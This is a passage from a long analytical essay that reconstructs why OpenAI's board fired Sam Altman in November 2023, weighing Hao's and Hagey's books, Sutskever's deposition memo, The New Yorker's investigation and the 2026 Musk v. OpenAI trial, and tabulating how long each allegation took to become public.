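According to the passages on Slashdot, the directors had found out for themselves by the time Sutskever made that remark that Altman was keeping things from them, including a breach of the Deployment Safety Board's rules. Hao writes that several senior executives described his behaviour to them as abuse and manipulation, and that most of these executives stressed they could not trust what he said.

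The directors concluded, as quoted in Transformer's *Book Review*, that Altman had been "manipulating and lying to people so habitually" that he sometimes did not seem to believe his own words. They also came to think he was gradually obscuring their view of the company so that they could never check him.

Transformer reviewed both books and concluded from Hagey's that Murati and Sutskever, not the independent directors, had instigated the firing. Hao's account suggests that this is too simple. In her account, the directors already had their own doubts when the executives came to them, and the executives' stories confirmed what they suspected. Sutskever testified in the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript* that these directors asked him for his memo, which also suggests that they played a larger part than Transformer concluded.

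According to Transformer, Hao also reports that Altman seemingly lied to the directors while they were confronting him about lying. It is unclear when this happened, because the directors kept most of their evidence from him until after the vote. They may have confronted him earlier in the autumn about a single incident, or during the negotiations after they fired him. In either case, he would not have been answering the full set of complaints.

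According to Hao, the board lost because the directors never made their reasons clear, employees feared that they would not finish what they had started, and some employees stood to lose the chance to sell shares worth millions of dollars. When OpenAI seemed about to collapse, Sutskever lost his resolve and begged the other directors to reconsider. Hetzner and Ivanova concluded that Sutskever and Murati had moved too slowly and had failed to win over other key executives. WilmerHale had criticised the old board for moving too fast. Both criticisms can be right, since the directors rushed the vote and did very little beforehand to secure support for it.

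Hao writes that Altman had to return because "there was no other way to save OpenAI". It looked that way to the people inside the company, and Murati still held a similar view in 2026, when she said that the company would have "imploded" without her, according to The Next Web's *Mira Murati resurfaces after 18 months with a warning about AI governance*. Hao's claim is impossible to test. Hundreds of people had threatened to leave for Microsoft, but nobody knows how many would have gone once they had seen the directors' evidence.

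### What survived from 2023 and what changed

| Subject | Hao in November 2023 | Hao in May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| The board's reason | Unknown, but very likely connected with the clash over commercialisation | The directors could no longer trust what Altman told them |
| The split over ChatGPT | The main explanation for the crisis | Still there, as the setting |
| Sutskever's part | Perhaps a leader, perhaps a messenger | He told three directors that Altman was the wrong person to be in charge |
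| Sutskever's motive | Fear of superintelligence | That fear, together with a loss of faith in Altman |
| Murati | Not among the main characters | She took complaints about Altman to Toner two months before the firing |
| Altman's honesty | Some employees found him slightly duplicitous | Senior executives accused him of habitual lying |
| Why the staff revolted | Anger at the board's silence, and fear for their jobs, shares and visas | The board's lack of clarity, and fear for the company and their shares |
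| The public's role | None, because a tiny group made the decisions | None, for the same reason |

Hao's reporting on the company's culture and her explanation of the revolt held up well. Her account changed mainly on what the directors had heard in private, which employees could not have told her about in 2023.

In 2023 Hao said she could not tell what Altman truly believed. In Scientific American's *OpenAI's Secrets are Revealed in Empire of AI*, she still found it "really hard to figure out" whether he believed the grand claims about artificial general intelligence or just found them politically useful. After 260 interviews, she had many more people who said Altman had lied to them, but they were still inferring that he knew his statements were false.

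Hao's account agrees closely with Hagey's, which gives both some support. Hao says in *An Excerpt from Empire of AI* that she finished the book in January 2025, two months before Hagey's excerpt appeared in the Journal, so she can't simply have followed it. The accounts also differ in ways that suggest separate reporting. In Hagey's, Altman promised both Sutskever and Pachocki that they could set the direction of research. In Hao's, he privately took Pachocki's side and did not tell Sutskever. The result for Sutskever was much the same in both.

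But an encyclopedia entry on *Empire of AI* says the two writers relied on similar sources. Only a handful of people took part in these conversations, and Murati supplied most of the screenshots. If she was wrong about something, both books probably repeat the error. In his interview with The Verge, Farrow praised both writers' work but thought that nobody had a definitive understanding of the firing even after their reporting.

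### How far the early explanation was mistaken

The November 2023 article's thesis was wrong, or at least badly incomplete, as an account of what the directors voted on. The people in Hao's book who went to the directors complained mostly about being misled, played off against each other or punished for objecting. Disagreements about speed, such as Murati's worry about testing, were only one complaint among several. The Economist, comparing the two books, concluded that Altman's lieutenants and the board lost trust in him because he told them conflicting stories and gave evasive answers about investments.

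The commercial pressure was still real, and some of it was directly related to the charge of dishonesty. Hao writes that Altman was "seemingly trying to circumvent safety processes for expediency". OpenAI was racing to release models and the Deployment Safety Board stood in the way, which gave Altman a motive to be less than truthful about that committee. Some of the most specific accusations against him concern what he said about it.

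The pressure to release AI products explains much less about the other allegations against Altman. He had no product deadline to meet when he allegedly made up McCauley's opinion of Toner. Telling two scientists incompatible things about their research slowed OpenAI down. Managers at Loopt, which was not an AI company, had complained years earlier that he said things that weren't true.

A defender could offer a kinder explanation that covers more of these cases. A partner at Y Combinator told Hagey that Altman tries to do the right thing but is "conflict avoidant, not a great communicator", and sometimes moves so fast that he breaks trust. This fits the quarrel between Sutskever and Pachocki very well, since a man who hates confrontation might avoid telling a famous scientist that he had lost. It fits the remark about McCauley badly, because someone who avoids conflict doesn't usually start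 one between two of his own directors.

By June 2025 the common understanding had begun to shift. Fortune (2025) wrote that people at first attributed the firing to worries about Altman's leadership and communication, particularly on AI safety. It then cited Hao's reporting on Murati among the evidence that executives had questioned whether Altman was suitable for the job.

The older explanation persisted, however, even in Hao's own book. Big Think's interviewer summarised her introduction as presenting the firing as "the result of an ideological rift", with the evidence about trust coming much later. A reader who stopped after the introduction would learn roughly what The Atlantic had published in 2023. Fortune's coverage of the book's release put the bunker in the headline and the complaints about Altman further down. The bunker makes a better story than a misreported safety approval, but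 focusing on it makes Sutskever look like a mystic and leaves out that he was also a manager who had a folder of screenshots.

### Power and personal trust

Hao and Hagey tell a similar story about November 2023 but draw different lessons from it. Hagey focuses on Altman, and Transformer's reviewer was struck by how little he changes over the decades. The trouble at Loopt and Y Combinator recurs at OpenAI with far more at stake. On this reading, the board's problem was Altman, and a more straightforward chief executive could have run the same organisation without a crisis.

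Hao told Hendrix that it did not matter whether "Sam stays, Sam goes", because almost no one in the world had a say in developing a technology that might affect everyone. She told Big Think that the directors had arguably done their job. OpenAI's founders had written rules under which the board should fire a chief executive who no longer served the mission, she said, and the board had done so, but the attempt had failed spectacularly. She concluded that companies cannot regulate themselves, even with a structure as inventive as OpenAI's.

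She ended the Atlantic adaptation on the same point eighteen months later, describing the firing as a power struggle among "a tiny handful of Silicon Valley elites". In the book she compares the leading AI companies to colonial empires, saying they take other people's work, data and land while promising progress. In this account, the directors who fired Altman were another small group making decisions in private, rather than champions of the public.

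Hao held this view before she knew why the board had acted, and learning the reasons did not change it. The view is sturdy because it doesn't depend on whether Murati or Altman remembers a meeting correctly, but for the same reason, the evidence about the firing is a weak test of it. She could have drawn the same conclusion about a technology controlled by so few people if the directors had fired Altman over a product launch or a financial scandal.

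Her reading better explains why the board lost. The directors had the legal authority to dismiss Altman, but Microsoft could offer computing power and jobs, investors had the money for the share sale, and the staff could leave. An honest chief executive with the same allies would have been just as hard to remove. Hagey's reading better explains why the directors tried to remove him, and why they acted in November 2023, after commercial pressure had already been building for a year. They had learned about the Startup Fund that summer, Murati talked to Toner in September, and the alleged remark about McCauley came in October.

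The two accounts also overlap in Hao's description of a chief executive who kept the board from seeing what he was doing. Directors who depend on management for information have only as much power as management's honesty allows. Altman's alleged personal failing was also a structural problem, because OpenAI's rules gave the board the power to fire him but no reliable way to find out when it should.

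Reviewers have criticised *Empire of AI* for its polemics. The Economist thought Hao went too far in likening AI companies to colonial empires. Transformer called her reporting "exemplary" but objected that she dismisses catastrophic risks as speculative. Sutskever and some of the directors took those risks very seriously. Because Hao regards such fears as close to religion, she may give too little weight to the possibility that they were a sensible reason for wanting an honest person in charge. Transformer thought Hagey, by contrast, was sometimes too quick to let Altman have the last word. Although Hao was hostile to OpenAI and Hagey had Altman's cooperation, both described the same breakdown of trust.

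## The memos in court and in a magazine investigation

Most of what Hagey and Hao reported about November 2023 came from people who had agreed to talk to them. Ilya Sutskever, however, was required to testify in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. On 1 October 2025, nearly two years after the firing, he spent a long day in San Francisco answering lawyers' questions under oath and on video.

### How the lawsuit forced evidence out

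Musk first sued in February 2024, arguing that OpenAI's leaders had abandoned the nonprofit mission he had funded. Before an American civil case goes to trial, each side can demand documents and question witnesses, including people on neither side. A witness can keep conversations with his own lawyer private, but he can't refuse to answer just because the subject is awkward or he wants to avoid a quarrel with old colleagues.

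Lawyers can keep this material confidential for months, and Sutskever's side marked his deposition highly confidential from the start. The public sees it once someone files it in court and the judge leaves it unsealed. By January 2026, thousands of pages had been unsealed, and Heath (2026) drew on them in *20+ revelations from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*. Once the trial began, The Verge (2026) kept a running list of exhibits and noted that Brockman's diary and emails between Altman and Sutskever had already come out.

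The dispute about the nonprofit covered Altman's firing because Musk alleged that Microsoft had helped engineer a "coup" in 2023 and seize OpenAI's board, according to California Insider. He also wanted to prove that management had hidden important decisions from the board. A magistrate judge ruled that the events of November 2023 were relevant. Sutskever's lawyer, Simona Agnolucci, objected all day that the questions were a waste of time.

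Musk owned a competing AI company and wanted the court to remove Altman, so his lawyers had an interest in drawing out testimony that hurt Altman. They gave Sutskever copies of exhibits with passages already highlighted, which OpenAI's lawyer protested at the end of the session. But OpenAI's lawyers also questioned Sutskever, and they had strong reason to look for weaknesses in his account.

### What Sutskever wrote and why

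According to the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, Musk's lawyer Steven Molo showed Sutskever a 52-page memo, which Sutskever agreed he had sent to D'Angelo, Toner and McCauley. On its first page, he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", of undermining his executives and of pitting them against one another. This was much blunter than the directors' announcement, which mentioned Altman's lack of candour but not how he treated his executives.

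Sutskever thought D'Angelo had most likely asked for the memo, though all three independent directors might have. They had already discussed Altman with Sutskever, who recalled D'Angelo asking whether he had screenshots. D'Angelo was the only one of the four directors to keep his seat, and four months later he joined the new board in declaring full confidence in Altman.

Sutskever withheld the memo from Altman because he thought that if Altman learned of the discussions, "he would just find a way to make them disappear". He used a disappearing email because he feared a leak. When Molo asked what harm a leak would do, Sutskever cited only "a generalized concern". On 20 November, OpenAI's employees complained in their letter that the board had never produced written evidence, although its independent directors had received 52 pages of it.

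Molo asked Sutskever what action he had thought appropriate, and Sutskever answered, "Termination." He had been considering firing Altman for at least a year, but he objected to the word "planning" because it had not seemed feasible for most of that time. He had been waiting for a board whose majority was "not obviously friendly with Sam", and he got one after several directors left in quick succession.

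Altman's supporters can fairly say that Sutskever was gathering evidence for a conclusion he had already reached, because he wanted Altman gone well before anyone asked him for screenshots. The vote count also fits this account, since with nine directors he would have needed a fifth vote.

Sutskever wrote a similar memo about Brockman and sent it to the board too. Musk's lawyers did not have it. Sutskever said that "various lawyers" had copies, and Agnolucci stopped him from saying much more. After 8 p.m., Molo said the deposition would stay open until he got the memo. Agnolucci answered that his team had known about it for some time and had never asked for it. The memo, which did not come out that day, was the document most likely to explain why the directors had removed Brockman as chairman, since they had given no reason.

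### What he had not checked

Sarah Eddy, a lawyer for OpenAI, went through the memo and asked Sutskever how he knew each thing in it. She spent little time arguing that the memo was false.

| What Sutskever wrote | Where he got it | Whether he checked |
|---|---|---|
| Y Combinator pushed Altman out for similar behaviour | Murati, describing a conversation with Lightcap | He did not ask Lightcap |
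| Stripe, a payments company, had "essentially fired" Brockman | Murati | He did not ask Brockman |
| Altman misreported Jason Kwon's opinion about GPT-4 Turbo and the Deployment Safety Board | Murati's screenshots | He did not ask Kwon |
| Altman retaliated subtly when Murati gave him feedback | Material from Murati, including her review of Altman | He did not ask Diane Yoon, who had sat in on their meetings |
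| Altman told Sutskever and Jakub Pachocki conflicting things about how the company would be run | Sutskever's own dealings with Altman | He knew part of it first-hand |

Murati gave Sutskever most or all of the screenshots, as well as a picture of texts between Altman and Brockman and the story that Altman had pitted her against Dario Amodei's sister Daniela. "I fully believed the information that Mira was giving me," Sutskever said. When Eddy asked why he hadn't spoken to the people he named, Sutskever said it had not occurred to him.

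The Y Combinator item is the weakest. It reached the directors third-hand, from Lightcap to Murati to Sutskever, and Paul Graham has since denied that Y Combinator fired Altman. A board deciding whether to dismiss someone for untruthfulness should not have had to rely on a rumour about his previous job.

The GPT-4 Turbo item is better supported than Sutskever's answers made it sound. He did not know whether the model had gone through the Deployment Safety Board, or whether Altman had wanted it to. But by Hagey's account, Murati had checked with Kwon herself and had Altman's message in writing. However, she chose which screenshots to supply, and neither Sutskever nor the directors could tell what she had left out.

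One item helps Altman. In a passage about the years before Anthropic, Sutskever complained that Dario Amodei had wanted to run all of OpenAI's research and have Brockman fired, and that Altman had neither accepted nor rejected these conditions. Sutskever told Eddy that he thought the conditions were unfair and that Altman should have refused them outright. This complaint about indecision seems out of place in a document whose first page accuses Altman of lying.

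Eddy asked whether he had since learned facts that changed his view. He said no, but that he had learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge for matters like this". He added that secondhand knowledge could be very useful, but was an invitation to investigate further.

Sutskever had partly acted on that principle in 2023. At several points in the memo, he suggested people the directors might want to talk to, including Bob McGrew and Nick Ryder. He didn't know whether anyone had followed up, and he had never discussed it with the other directors. The memo was a decent list of leads, but some of the directors may have treated it as a finished investigation. They also had their own evidence, such as Toner's discovery about the GPT-4 approvals. Sutskever called the process "rushed" and blamed the board's inexperience, which is close to what WilmerHale had concluded.

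Sutskever had conflicting interests. He had left OpenAI in 2024 to found Safe Superintelligence, another AI company, but he still owned a large stake in OpenAI and thought it was probably paying his legal fees. Agnolucci would not let him say how much the stake was worth, but at the trial he valued it at about $7 billion. With that much money in OpenAI, he had little to gain from calling its chief executive a liar. He could easily have softened the charge after two years, but he withdrew none of it. He no longer sounded as if he expected a better alternative, though. He told Eddy that whoever ended up in charge of artificial general intelligence would probably be skilled in the ways of power, and that picking one would be like "choosing between different politicians".

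### The merger talks with Anthropic

In the deposition, Sutskever also described a proposal for Anthropic to merge with OpenAI and take over its leadership. He said Toner told him and the other directors about it on a call on the Saturday or Sunday after the firing. He did not know whether she had approached Anthropic or Anthropic had approached her. The directors then held a call with Dario and Daniela Amodei and at least one other person from Anthropic. He remembered the Anthropic participants as excited about the idea but concerned about practical obstacles, which he could not describe. The talks ended almost immediately.

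Sutskever was "very unhappy about" the merger. He said that none of the other directors opposed it and that Toner had seemed the most supportive. Toner has publicly called his version untrue. Sutskever confirmed the talks again at the trial, so it is safe to say that a call took place, but his word is the only evidence that Toner was the most supportive.

Eddy had led up to this by asking Sutskever about Toner's link to Open Philanthropy and Karnofsky's marriage to Daniela Amodei. The order of events counts against the inference a jury could draw from these connections, that Toner's friends at Anthropic were behind the firing. By Sutskever's account, the proposal came after the vote, when the directors had lost their chief executive and were about to lose their staff. He said he had wanted Altman out for a year but had wanted nothing to do with Anthropic.

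Still, it was a poor idea, because the directors needed OpenAI's employees to stay and were considering handing them over to a competitor whose founders had left OpenAI three years earlier.

Another exchange from that weekend helps to explain why Sutskever changed sides. Executives told the directors that OpenAI would be destroyed unless Altman came back, and that its destruction would be inconsistent with its mission. Toner answered that it would be consistent, and Sutskever recalled her putting it even more directly. Her answer was a defensible interpretation of the nonprofit's duties, since the board owed its loyalty to humanity and not to the company, but it was a terrible thing to tell people whose jobs were at stake. Sutskever said he could imagine extreme circumstances in which she would be right, but in November 2023 the answer was "definitely 'No' for me".

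### The New Yorker's investigation

Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz published their investigation of Altman in The New Yorker on 6 April 2026, 871 days after the firing and three weeks before the trial. They had worked on it for about 18 months, and it ran to about 16,000 words, roughly a third the length of *The Great Gatsby*, according to Daring Fireball's *Let Us Learn to Show Our Friendship for a Man* (2026).

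Farrow and Marantz spoke to more than a hundred people, including Altman's defenders. Altman gave them several interviews, and Farrow said they talked to him more than a dozen times during the final fact-check. They also read the memos. Hagey and Hao had described some of what Sutskever gave the directors, but Farrow and Marantz could quote the documents and compare them with what the people involved remembered. According to Semafor, they also had notes by Dario Amodei. Amodei had left OpenAI almost three years before the firing, so his complaints can't have come from the disputes of 2023.

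The New Yorker put Sutskever's material at about seventy pages, while he testified under oath to 52. The figures probably differ because the 52 pages are the memo on Altman alone. The page numbers that Eddy read out fit that length, since the second page was numbered 529 and the highest number she read was 570. If the magazine's figure includes the memo on Brockman, that memo would be about 18 pages long, but nobody has published its length. The seventy pages could also include supporting documents that Sutskever did not count.

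Marantz and Farrow found a long accumulation of incidents, many of them small. People in Silicon Valley had wondered for years what single terrible thing the memos might contain, but "there is not one smoking gun," Marantz said in the interview broadcast by WNYC Studios. Altman's colleagues told the reporters that he had claimed to be a champion ping-pong player and then turned out to be one of the worst in the office. Altman said this was probably a joke.

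Farrow also described more serious incidents. In one, before Anthropic existed, Altman summoned Dario and Daniela Amodei to a meeting and accused them of working against him, naming another executive as his source. They called in the executive, who denied having said it. Altman then denied having said it himself, according to someone who was there. This closely resembles the dispute over McCauley's opinion of Toner, in which Altman also allegedly attributed to a colleague a statement she hadn't made. The Amodeis are not neutral, since they now run OpenAI's main competitor, but the resemblance is hard to explain as coordination with the 2023 directors, who were complaining about something else.

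The reporters also found that OpenAI's leaders had once considered a plan to offer its technology to competing governments, playing the United States, China and Russia off against each other. Klonick, Farrow and Marantz (2026) discuss this as the "country plan" in *Sam Altman with Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz*. Some employees threatened to quit over it. OpenAI says it was one of many ideas and never went ahead. The plan may be relevant to the judgement of the people who considered it, but it isn't evidence that Altman misled his board.

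Farrow said that most of the people he and Marantz interviewed had found they could not rely on what Altman told them. This may overstate how common that view was, because people with a grievance are more likely to speak to an investigative reporter. Farrow and Marantz also spent months investigating lurid allegations about Altman's private life that rivals, including intermediaries for Musk, were circulating. They found no evidence for the allegations and reported that they appeared to be untrue.

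### Altman's explanation

Altman told the two reporters that he had been too averse to conflict. Farrow said Altman talked about being a people pleaser, admitted he had had problems with this and believed he had changed over time. Farrow found this more sincere than Altman's earlier answers and thought it very likely true. Farrow came away thinking that Altman is not a villain and often believes what he says when he says it.

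A dread of arguments could explain some of Altman's behavior, though probably not all of it. Someone who dreads an argument might well leave Dario Amodei's demands unresolved instead of turning them down. He might even tell his chief technology officer that the lawyers had already settled a question about safety review, to avoid arguing with her about it. But it is hard to see why such a person would call two colleagues into a room and accuse them of plotting.

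Even if Altman acted out of timidity rather than ambition, the board had much the same problem. The directors needed to know whether a safety committee had approved a model, and wrong answers would have left them misinformed whatever his motive. Farrow thought much the same, saying that Altman's trait was understandable but that this "doesn't explain it away".

### The witnesses at the trial

The trial opened in Oakland, California, at the end of April 2026. Two weeks in, Bloomberg Law's *Musk v. Altman Comes Down to Credibility* (2026) reported that no smoking-gun document, text or contract had appeared. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers said the case came down to "who the jurors are going to believe".

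Musk's lawyers played Murati's recorded testimony on Wednesday 6 May. She confirmed the GPT-4 Turbo story and said that Altman had been "creating chaos", had at times deceived her and others, and had undermined her in her job. But she had wanted him to stay as chief executive and had pressed the directors for a fuller justification, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026). She had feared "the company completely blowing up".

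Jurors also saw texts between Mira Murati and Altman from the days when she was interim chief executive. He asked whether things were moving "directionally good or bad". "Sam this is very bad," she replied. The exchange became a popular internet joke, but it also shows that she was keeping Altman informed after the board fired him.

Sutskever appeared in person on Monday 11 May and repeated the charge of a "consistent pattern of lying". He called Altman's conduct "not conducive to any grand goal", including building safe artificial general intelligence. Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) reported that he had gathered evidence for about a year, which would look much more like a campaign than what he described in his deposition. There he had said only that he had considered removing Altman for that long, and that he collected screenshots when the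 directors asked.

Sutskever also testified under oath that he and Murati had discussed removing Altman "for a long time". That is hard to reconcile with her own sworn testimony that she wanted Altman to stay, and with her statement to staff in March 2024 that she had never supported the board's actions. She might have discussed it for months and then turned against it when it happened, or Sutskever might have mistaken her complaints for agreement. The directors had based much of their case on the two of them wanting the same thing.

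Sutskever said he had stayed off the internet for most of the weekend after the vote and had not known at first about Microsoft's offer to hire Altman and the staff. *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) reports that he signed the letter supporting Altman's return to try to save the company from destruction. He did not say he had stopped believing what was in his memo.

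Toner's testimony, also on video, added little to her 2024 podcast interview, as Robertson and Lopatto (2026) noted in *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*. She said the decision began when Sutskever confided his concerns to her, and she described a pattern of behaviour involving Altman's honesty and candour and "his resistance of board oversight". Her consistency over two years gives her account some weight, but it is not independent corroboration.

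Shivon Zilis, who was a director when OpenAI released ChatGPT, corroborated part of it. She testified that the board had "voiced extreme concern" about a release "without any semblance of board communication". She left the board months before the firing, so she had no vote of her own to defend. However, she was not a disinterested witness in Musk's lawsuit, because she works for Neuralink, one of his companies, and is the mother of four of his children.

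Altman took the stand on Tuesday 12 May. Molo first asked whether he was completely trustworthy. "I believe so," Altman said, according to Bloomberg Government. Molo said that people Altman had done business with had called him deceptive and a liar. "I have heard people say that," Altman answered. He told the jury that he believed he was "an honest and trustworthy businessperson". He also said that he felt bad about the misunderstandings with the old board but had never intended to deceive it.

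Altman was denying that he intended to deceive anyone, which is compatible with what he told The New Yorker, because someone can tell people what they want to hear for years without thinking of it as deception. Molo also pressed him about the terms of his return in 2023, which included the departure of the old directors. Altman said he had gone back at the board's invitation because he "cared about the mission and the people".

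### A verdict about a deadline

On Monday 18 May the nine jurors took less than two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers accepted it at once and dismissed the case. WNYC's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* quoted her saying "a substantial amount of evidence" supported their finding.

The jury found that Musk had missed a three-year limit for bringing his claims, so it never decided their merits (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*). The verdict therefore doesn't show whether the jurors thought Altman was honest. PBS reported that Musk called the result a "terrible precedent" and vowed to appeal.

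Most of the case's information about the firing was already public by then. The testimony and exhibits stayed public whoever won.

### The books against the sworn evidence

Both books came out before Sutskever's deposition, so the lawyers could ask him about some of the books' claims. Eddy read him two passages from Hagey's article. Sutskever had not spoken to Hagey and did not know who had.

| Claim in the books | Evidence under oath | Result |
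|---|---|---|
| Sutskever waited until the board's make-up allowed Altman's removal | Sutskever agreed, and said he had considered it for at least a year | Confirmed |
| Sutskever expected employees to cheer the firing | He had expected them not to feel strongly either way | Corrected |
| Murati supplied most of the screenshots | Sutskever said most or all came from her | Confirmed |
| Altman falsely told Murati that the lawyers had exempted GPT-4 Turbo | Murati said that, as she understood it, he was not telling the truth | Confirmed as her belief |
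| Altman told Sutskever and Pachocki incompatible things | Sutskever said so, and Eddy questioned whether it amounted to lying | Confirmed by one of the two |
| Altman used meetings with human resources to keep Murati from talking to the board | Sutskever had not spoken to Yoon, who was present | Still rests on Murati |
| Sutskever talked of a bunker for OpenAI's scientists | The reported testimony did not cover it | Untouched |

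Hagey's source was slightly wrong to say that Sutskever expected the staff to cheer, because he expected them to be indifferent. He misjudged them either way, but expecting indifference gave him less reason to prepare an explanation than expecting cheers would have.

Sutskever's testimony was least helpful on the incident that Zvi considered enough by itself to justify the firing. According to Hagey, Altman told Sutskever that McCauley wanted Toner off the board. Sutskever testified that he had found Toner's paper "not far from obviously inappropriate" for a director, and that at one point he had supported removing her or asking her to leave. He remembered discussing it with Altman, but when Eddy asked what they had said, he said he did not remember the specifics.

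## Why the reasons took months and years to come out

The accusation that best fits the board's statement about Altman's candour concerns what he told Sutskever about McCauley and Toner. A person who knew about the board's discussions described the episode to The New Yorker within two weeks of the firing, and four more newsrooms had reported it by 9 December 2023. Sutskever, testifying under oath two years later, could not recall what Altman had told him, so the early news reports gave the public more information about the accusation than his testimony did.

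The books and the long magazine investigation get most of the credit for explaining the firing because their writers were slow and thorough. How much credit they deserve depends on when each fact first became public and who had been withholding it.

### The disclosure lag of eight facts

Counting from the firing on 17 November 2023, a report on 8 December has a disclosure lag of 21 days, and Toner's interview of 28 May 2024 has a lag of 193 days. The five-day window closed on 22 November, so subtracting 5 from a lag gives the number of days between the window closing and the disclosure.

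| Fact or allegation | First public | Where | Type of source | Lag in days | Against the five-day window |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altman had tried to remove Toner over her paper | 21 November 2023 | The New York Times | Anonymous, plus an email | 4 | 1 day before it closed |
| He misrepresented directors' views of Toner to one another | 1 December 2023 | The New Yorker | Anonymous | 14 | 9 days late |
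| Senior staff had complained of psychological abuse | 8 December 2023 | The Washington Post | Anonymous | 21 | 16 days late |
| He legally owned the OpenAI Startup Fund | February 2024 | A statement by OpenAI | Named (the company) | 76 to 104 | 71 to 99 days late |
| Murati had criticised him to the board | 7 March 2024 | The New York Times | Anonymous, then Murati herself | 111 | 106 days late |
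| He gave the board inaccurate information about safety processes | 28 May 2024 | The TED AI Show | Named (Toner) | 193 | 188 days late |
| He misreported the legal department's view of GPT-4 Turbo | By 29 March 2025 | The Wall Street Journal | Unnamed people and a screenshot | At most 498 | Up to 493 days late |
| Sutskever's memo accused him of "a consistent pattern of lying" | By 6 November 2025 | Deposition transcript | Sworn, with the document | At most 720 | Up to 715 days late |

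The last two dates are the latest possible, so the true lags may be slightly shorter. The blogger Manton Reece was quoting Hagey's excerpt by 29 March 2025, and Sutskever's transcript was circulating by 6 November, five weeks after he testified.

The median lag is about 100 days, twenty times the length of the window. Only one fact came out in time, on the Tuesday, after nearly all the staff had signed the letter. None of the four examples Toner later gave on the podcast was public by then.

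The directors knew all eight of these things when they voted on 16 November, so the lags measure how long it took somebody who knew a fact, or had a document, to give it to a reporter or a lawyer.

### Time and interviews

The firing surprised the reporters who covered OpenAI. In The Wall Street Journal's *Behind Sam Altman's Firing* (2024), one reporter remembers being on the way to buy a sandwich, and another was in the woods with a Girl Scout troop. A third learned of it in a text from their father and did not believe it. Field covered the whole crisis for The Verge while backpacking in Patagonia. She had no laptop and wrote in the notes app on her phone.

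Nilay Patel, The Verge's editor-in-chief, recalled on The Verge's podcast that a source called him at 7 p.m. on the Friday of the firing to say that people were going to try to get Altman back. If he has the hour right, the effort to reinstate Altman began within about four hours of the announcement. Patel spent the weekend reporting on that effort. This was sensible, because the story changed constantly and many sources were eager to talk, but it left him and his colleagues less time to look into the board's reasons.

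Later writers had far more time and interviewed more people. Hao and Warzel had ten interviews for their first article. Hao had more than 260 for her book, Hagey more than 200, and Farrow and Marantz spoke to over a hundred people in 18 months. But access to a director, or to somebody a director had confided in, mattered more than the number of interviews. In December, The Washington Post attributed its story about frightened employees to two people, and The New Yorker attributed its account of the attempt to remove Toner to one. Hao went on questioning employees after the firing and learned nothing about the board's reasons, because none of them knew.

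Time also let reporters go back to the same few people until they changed their minds. *OpenAI Saga Part 4* describes Hagey pursuing the major sources for more than a year. Mike Isaac of The New York Times has described people confirming things they had earlier denied. A reporter whose source denies a claim when the story is due that night will usually have to leave it out. If the source was lying, the reporter can get the claim confirmed only by asking again months later.

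Some of the delay was just the time it takes to publish a book. Hao finished hers in January 2025, and it came out about four months later, on 20 May.

### The directors' silence

Patel and Farrow mainly blamed the directors, who would not talk. Patel said that he and everyone he knew had tried to reach them. Journalists are not supposed to advise their sources, but he eventually warned, "This will go away if you don't start explaining yourself."

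According to Farrow, Nadella, like the reporters, could not get anyone to explain the firing to him. He called Reid Hoffman, a former OpenAI director, who called around and also learned nothing. People then looked for the usual reasons for such a sudden dismissal, such as embezzlement or a sex crime, and found no sign of them. Farrow said that some of the investors who fought for Altman's return now think they should have been more worried, and would have been if they had known the full claims. That explanation is convenient for investors who backed Altman and later came to doubt him, but it fits what Nadella was asking at the time.

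Farrow attributes the silence to "what some of them now acknowledge as bad legal advice" given to the directors. The advice is not public, so outsiders can't tell whether it was bad or only cautious. AIChief's *Still Watching Tasha McCauley's Deposition?*, a summary of The Verge's court coverage, also judges the advice to have been poor, based on McCauley's and Toner's testimony. But it notes that the evidence did not establish whether the board had sought legal advice about the firing at all.

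Legal advice was probably one reason the directors said so little. The New York Times reported in December 2023 that they gave executives legal reasons for not elaborating, and OpenAI's summary of the WilmerHale review lists "advisors to the prior Board" among the people interviewed. A careful lawyer would have had good grounds to recommend saying little, because a director who publicly calls a chief executive a liar, and gives an example, may have to prove it in a defamation suit. Altman was thinking about litigation too. In texts to Murati early on the Monday, quoted by Field, he said he was willing to walk away if that would help, but wondered whether the directors were "ramped up for crazy lawsuits against me".

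Such advice protects a client in a lawsuit that might come a year later, but the directors' immediate danger was that their employees would leave by Wednesday.

Lawyers on the company's side were also pressing them. *One of the two female OpenAI board members replaced* (Robison, 2023) reported that Toner accused a company lawyer of trying to pressure her with an "intimidation" tactic. According to The Decoder, she said in that context that OpenAI's collapse could be consistent with its mission. Sutskever remembered the remark as a reply to executives. Both accounts may be right, since a lawyer could have been in the room with the executives, but in Toner's version the remark sounds more like a retort than a policy.

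The board said slightly more on Sunday 19 November, in a further statement standing by its decision. It said that "Sam's behavior and lack of transparency in his interactions with the board" had undermined the directors' ability to supervise the company. This was a little stronger than the candour statement and ruled out a few innocent readings, but it again gave no example. Murati, who was still interim chief executive, texted Nadella that she was not putting her name on a statement, apparently this one.

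After Altman returned on 22 November, the directors had a new reason to wait, because WilmerHale was investigating. Toner gave the Journal an interview that appeared on 7 December, 20 days after the firing, but declined to go into detail about the reasons. The review ended on 8 March 2024, 107 days after Altman's return. Toner then waited another 81 days before the podcast, so the review can explain a little over half of her delay.

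### Protecting Murati

Hagey gives a more specific reason for the directors' silence in November. In a passage that Reece quoted, she writes that they felt they "couldn't divulge" that Murati had supplied some of their most detailed evidence. They had counted on her to calm the employees while they looked for a chief executive, but she was leading the revolt instead.

This explains well why nobody outside the board saw the documents. Most of the screenshots came from Murati's conversations, and anyone at OpenAI who saw one would have known whose it was. It explains much less well why the directors gave no examples. Of the six main allegations in Hagey's account, only two rested on Murati: the false claim about the lawyers and the pressure not to talk to the board. Toner had checked the safety approvals herself, a director had found out about the fund, and McCauley could have denied in her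 own name what Altman had attributed to her. The directors could have published those three allegations without mentioning Murati or showing a screenshot.

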